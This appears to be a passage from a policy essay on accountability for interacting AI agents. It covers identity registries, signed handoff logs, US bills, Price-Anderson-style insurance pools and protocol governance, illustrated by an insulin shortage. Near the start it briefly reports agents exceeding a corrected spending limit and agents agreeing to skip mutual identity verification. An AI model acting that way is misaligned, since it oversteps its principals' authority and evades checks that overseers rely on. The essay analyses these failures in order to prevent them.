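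An agent's authority can change during a negotiation, so checking it only at the start is not enough. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer mistakenly authorises an agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Cancelling a credential is harder still without a central provider, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might accept it. Current decentralised systems therefore use credentials that expire quickly, which doesn't suit agents that run for months.

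Ordinary software should verify agents' identities because, unlike a language model, it cannot be persuaded to ignore its instructions. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents that were supposed to verify each other's identity occasionally agreed to skip the step.

### Logs that several firms can trust

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record of every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Such a record would give courts evidence they often lack now.

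Competing firms may not trust one another's records. Reid and colleagues suggest that each firm sign the records of its own agents' actions. A shared identity system would link these records, and the log would show any later changes. A signature stops the firm from later disowning the record, but does not prove that the action took place.

In the insulin case, a log of handoffs would contain only valid orders and deliveries. Investigators would also need to know what each agent had inferred, especially that the allocation agent took a smaller order as a sign of lower demand. Reid and colleagues call recording these inferences interpretation logging. The log would also have to cover the carrier's human planner, because the planner's decisions were part of the loop and a system designed only for agents would not record them.

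A medicines regulator would also need the right to search logs across firms, which is what makes the audit trail for American share trading useful to regulators. Reid and colleagues also recommend deciding beforehand which roles are accountable, and the registry could record who held the accountable role for the region's insulin.

### Three American bills

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is the most detailed American proposal on agent identity. It is still a discussion draft, released on 29 June 2026. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, explains that it is mainly a consumer protection measure. Online platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers would have to admit agents that their users choose. An agent's provider would have to register it with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency.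 The agent would have to keep real-time records that its user could see, and could not pass its authority to another agent without the user's permission. It would also have to make clear to other websites that it had valid authorisation, according to *AI AGENT Act* (2026), published by Senator Warner's office.

The FTC would leave much of the checking to independent certifiers. In any action against the provider, a certified agent would be presumed to have met its duties unless the other side proved otherwise. A certifier like TRUSTe could therefore make a victim's position worse. Goodman also doubts that anyone can reliably verify that an agent is still serving its user.

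The AI INSIGHT Act, which House Republicans introduced on 18 November, would require government agencies to identify and monitor the AI agents on federal networks and control what those agents can access, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The bill does not cover other networks.

The Stop Rogue AI Act would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write standards for agents. Representative Josh Gottheimer, one of its sponsors, told Axios (*New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026) that the bill would help companies identify the agents on their networks and "know exactly who's behind them." The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to follow them.

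The compulsory parts of these bills would probably not cover a pharmacy chain and a wholesaler trading with each other. Warner's draft would also require agents to be loyal to their users, but this would not help the insulin patient, who used neither agent.

### Privacy, evasion and cost

Operators can be identifiable without being named publicly. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold an operator's identity and release it when someone needs it for legal action, much as internet providers disclose information about their users in criminal investigations. A credential could also prove that a real person is responsible for an agent without revealing who. But any such system collects personal information that can leak, and people who fear exposure may be less willing to report wrongdoing.

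This is a strong objection to identifying everyone whose personal agent posts on a forum, but a weak one to identifying a medicine wholesaler, whose identity is already public. The wholesaler would care more about keeping its stock levels and prices private, and it could keep its signed records to itself until an authorised investigator asked for them. The case for compulsory identification therefore depends on what the agent does and whom it can hurt.

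Evading identification is already easy. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind them, or one for every 88. Someone who controls many identities can have them recommend one another to build a false reputation. A registry that linked each identity to a verified operator would expose this, but people who run agents on their own computers can stay out of it unless a bank or marketplace requires them to register.

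The cost would be harder for small businesses to bear. A national pharmacy chain can afford to connect its systems to a registry and store years of logs, while an independent village pharmacy might have to rely on a large platform to do so. Warner's draft is meant to help start-ups compete with such platforms, so a registry that is expensive to join could defeat that purpose.

### Insurance that does not mention agents

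Even if a victim can identify the operator, the operator may have no money to compensate them. Insurance could solve this. The operator would pay a premium and tell the insurer how it used its agents. The insurer would decide whether to cover the operator, set the price and conditions, and pay valid claims.

Most insurers that now cover agents do so unintentionally. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of the exposure comes under older kinds of policy, such as cyber and general liability, which neither mention agents nor charge for them. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believed that their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Some insurers have noticed the problem and begun to exclude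 AI from their policies, so a victim may not learn until after an accident whether the operator is covered.

Insurance can also make firms careless because somebody else bears the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by leaving part of each loss with the firm, charging more for riskier conduct, inspecting their customers and refusing claims after gross negligence. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when these efforts outweigh moral hazard, so that insurance reduces harm overall. Insurance is most likely to do so for catastrophes that hurt people other than the firm's customers, because market pressure gives the firm little reason to protect them. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer but did not fund the research.

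### How American nuclear plants share their losses

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the usual model for insuring a technology that could do more damage than one company can pay for. It encouraged private investment in nuclear power by capping what the industry could owe to the public after an accident. The money comes in layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's own insurance | Private insurers, in return for an annual premium | $500 million per site |
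| Shared layer | Every reactor in the pool, after the accident | Up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same reactors, if damage exceeds the layers above | Up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor |
| Further relief | Whatever source Congress chooses | No fixed amount |

Private insurers cover the first $500 million, which is the most they will sell, according to the Congressional Research Service. The pool includes 95 reactors, one of which has closed. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total at $15.5 billion per accident, or about $16.3 billion with the surcharge.

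If an accident causes $2 billion of damage, the plant's insurers pay the first $500 million. The owners of the 95 reactors pay the other $1.5 billion, about $15.8 million for each reactor. Every owner therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants.

Courts and officials still have a role in nuclear insurance. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance*, a federal court must approve a plan for who is paid first if payments exceed 15% of the shared layer. For the worst accidents, the law also stops plant owners from arguing that they were not at fault, but only if the commission declares that the accident qualifies.

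The shared layer is largely untested. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018) noted that no accident, including the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, had exceeded a plant's own insurance. It also warned that a yearly limit on each reactor's payments, which protects the owners' finances, could delay compensation. If an accident cost more than $16.3 billion, victims would depend on Congress for compensation beyond that amount.

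### What a pool for agent harms would need

At a panel in Washington in October 2026, experts discussed using Price-Anderson as a model for AI. According to Keith (2026), in *Panel*, they said the risk would be hard to price because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may have the same weaknesses.

Shared weaknesses are a harder problem for insurers. Suppose 10,000 firms in an insurance pool each have a 1% chance of losing €100,000 through an agent in a given year. The pool can expect to pay €10 million a year, or €1,000 per firm. If the losses are unrelated, about 100 firms will claim in a typical year and hardly ever more than 130, so the pool needs only modest reserves. If instead all the firms use the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a defect that hits them all, the average cost is still €10 million a year, but the pool pays nothing in 99 years out of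 100 and €1 billion in the other.

Real agents are somewhere between these extremes, but Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. That concentration also weakens the comparison with nuclear power. When one reactor has an accident, the other 94 are usually unharmed, so their operators can contribute to the pool. Firms that rely on the same defective model might all be making claims just when they have to pay into the pool.

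Insurers also lack good data. They normally set prices by looking at past claims, but the length of tasks that agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, so last year's claims involve much weaker systems. Trout and colleagues want insurers to test agents directly and to share a database of incidents, with compulsory disclosure of severe ones. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes to estimate losses from records of what an agent has done. An insurance scheme would therefore depend on the logs described above. It could also lead more firms to keep logs, since an insurer can refuse to cover those that don't.

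For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure at the model's supplier. They suggest covering the largest risks in other ways, such as government backing or a mutual insurer, which its policyholders own. In an earlier paper, Trout favours a compulsory scheme for a few major AI developers, limited to catastrophes. Each developer would have a reason to watch the others, as nuclear operators do, and the list of members would be short. Price-Anderson works partly because every reactor needs a licence, whereas no one has a list of everyone who runs agents.

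A scheme for catastrophes would not cover the insulin patient, whose loss is €300,000. Car insurance is a better model for ordinary harms. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, funded by a levy on insurers, compensates victims of uninsured or untraceable drivers. A similar fund could pay people harmed by an ownerless agent.

If no firm was at fault, the patient would still receive nothing unless a legislature made one of the firms strictly liable or created a fund that pays regardless of fault.

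### The companies that write agent protocols

A fund can pay for the next shortage, but preventing it may require changing how the agents communicate. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes two protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. The Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A) lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. Each agent publishes a card that lists what it can do and how other agents should authenticate themselves.

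The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit trade association for open-source software projects, now hosts both protocols. Google, which developed A2A, gave it to the foundation in June 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic, which created MCP, founded the Agentic AI Foundation within the Linux Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block. At launch, its top-tier members were those three companies plus Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft.

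The Agentic AI Foundation's governing board decides how to spend the foundation's money and which projects to accept. Each project's maintainers, the developers who look after its specification and code, make the technical decisions. Anyone can propose a change in public, and the maintainers decide whether to adopt it. Companies are free to use or ignore the resulting specification.

The board answers mainly to the member companies, and the maintainers to developers who use the protocol. Developers have influence because they can copy an open-source protocol and develop it separately if the maintainers treat them badly. The insulin patient has no such power. They could submit a proposal like anyone else, but they would first have to discover that a protocol had contributed to the empty shelf.

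This hardly matters for most technical choices, such as how to write a date, but a protocol can also affect who gets hurt. For instance, requiring a reason for cutting an order might have stopped the insulin loop. If every message had to name an accountable operator, victims could make claims more easily, but companies would bear more cost and risk. Those companies also have most of the influence over whether to accept these burdens.

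The maintainers have no duty to consult patients, though nothing suggests that they ignore safety. A company that dislikes a safety requirement can also choose another protocol. A fairer process would give consumer and patient groups money for technical advisers and require maintainers to publish a reasoned reply to the groups' proposals. This would give outsiders a way to obtain an explanation, though it would not make the foundation democratic.

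### Official standards

NIST is more independent of the companies. As part of the Commerce Department, it answers to the government and to Congress, which controls its budget. Srinivasan notes that NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with agent identity as a priority, and published a paper on adapting existing identity standards to agents.

NIST usually publishes drafts and invites comments, so a patients' group can take part more easily than it could in a software project. But companies have more staff to write comments and more of the technical knowledge that NIST needs. Forkast describes the agency as deeply engaged with industry and lists industry supporters of the Stop Rogue AI Act, including the security company Palo Alto Networks. Forkast also points out that the bill would create no enforcement agency and no duties for private companies in general.

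Voluntary standards can become hard to ignore. A government can require them in its contracts, a court can use them as evidence of what a careful firm does, and an insurer can make them a condition of cover. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, and it later wrote safety standards for electrical products. Trout and colleagues want the insurance industry to support similar standards for agents. In the insulin case, an insurer could refuse to cover any wholesaler whose allocation agent had no minimum stock for essential medicines. This might change the wholesaler's conduct sooner than a new law would, but only if the insurer expected to pay for shortages.

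### The case for several authorities

No single body could do all this work well. Elinor Ostrom, whose principles for managing shared resources some researchers have written into software, also defended polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities operate within the same field. Her research on American police departments in the 1970s challenged the common view that merging small forces into large ones would improve them. She found that the best size for an authority depended on the task. Small and medium-sized forces often did better at everyday work such as patrols, while a crime laboratory could usefully serve a larger area.

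The argument applies well to coordinating agents. A medicines regulator knows which shortages are dangerous but may know little about digital signatures, while a protocol body knows how agents exchange messages but not how long a diabetic can go without insulin. Different authorities can also try different rules and learn from the results, and one may notice a problem that another misses.

Writing about climate change in 2010, Ostrom accepted that separate authorities could adopt inconsistent rules, certify things badly and benefit from others' efforts without contributing. Each can also assume that a problem is someone else's job.

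This may already be happening with agent identity. Reid and colleagues report that the technical standards for decentralised credentials are mature but that no widely trusted body issues them to agents. Commercial platforms can identify their own agents but have no incentive to identify anyone else's. Reid and colleagues compare the missing issuer to Let's Encrypt, which helped make secure web connections nearly universal by issuing free certificates that browsers use to check websites. They think a government-funded standards body might be the best candidate to do the same for agents, but none has taken on the job.

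Emergency stops have a similar problem. If a failure spreads across several platforms, no operator can halt it alone. It is also unclear whether an operator that interrupted everyone's business to try to stop it would have legal protection. Each operator therefore has a reason to wait for another to act.

In the insulin case, each organization could have a respectable reason for doing nothing. The protocol's maintainers could say all the messages were valid, and the insurers could say none of their customers was at fault. A transport regulator could say merging half-empty runs is legal, and the medicines regulator could say it licenses firms and does not manage their software.

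The law could reduce this danger, without putting one body in charge of everything, by naming a default authority for each kind of serious harm. That authority would have to act until another formally accepted the case. For insulin, the obvious choice is the medicines regulator. It would open a case whenever a town had been without an essential medicine for a day, and it could pass the case to the transport regulator only if that regulator agreed. Thompson proposes something similar within a single organisation.

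### Who would do what in the insulin case

The table assumes that all three firms have joined a registry, signed their logs and bought insurance.

| Task | Registry and shared logs | Insurance or a pool | Protocol and standards bodies | What still needs a court or regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the parties | Link each agent to its firm, though the firms are already known here | Identifies the insurer behind each firm | Can require messages to name an operator | Compelling firms that refuse to register |
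| Preserve the evidence | Join the three firms' records, if these include the planner's decisions | Can make logging a condition of cover | Set a common format for records | Ordering disclosure and settling disputed facts |
| Pay the patient | Provide evidence for the claim | Pays if a firm is liable, or if the scheme covers harm without fault | No role | Deciding liability, or whether the patient qualifies under a no-fault scheme |
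| Change the rule | Show how the loop formed | Can demand a minimum stock before renewing a policy | Can require a reason for every cut in an order | Imposing a minimum insulin supply on every firm |

Private bodies could supply most of the evidence. They could also change the rule for firms that want insurance or use a particular protocol, but only a public authority could impose the change on a wholesaler that does neither.

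Payment depends most on the law, but a no-fault fund might not be expensive. If a case like this one happened once every five years in a region with 2,000 pharmacies, a levy of €30 a year on each pharmacy would cover the €300,000, excluding administrative costs. A legislature would have to create the levy, and if the fund refused to pay, someone independent of it would have to hear the patient's appeal.
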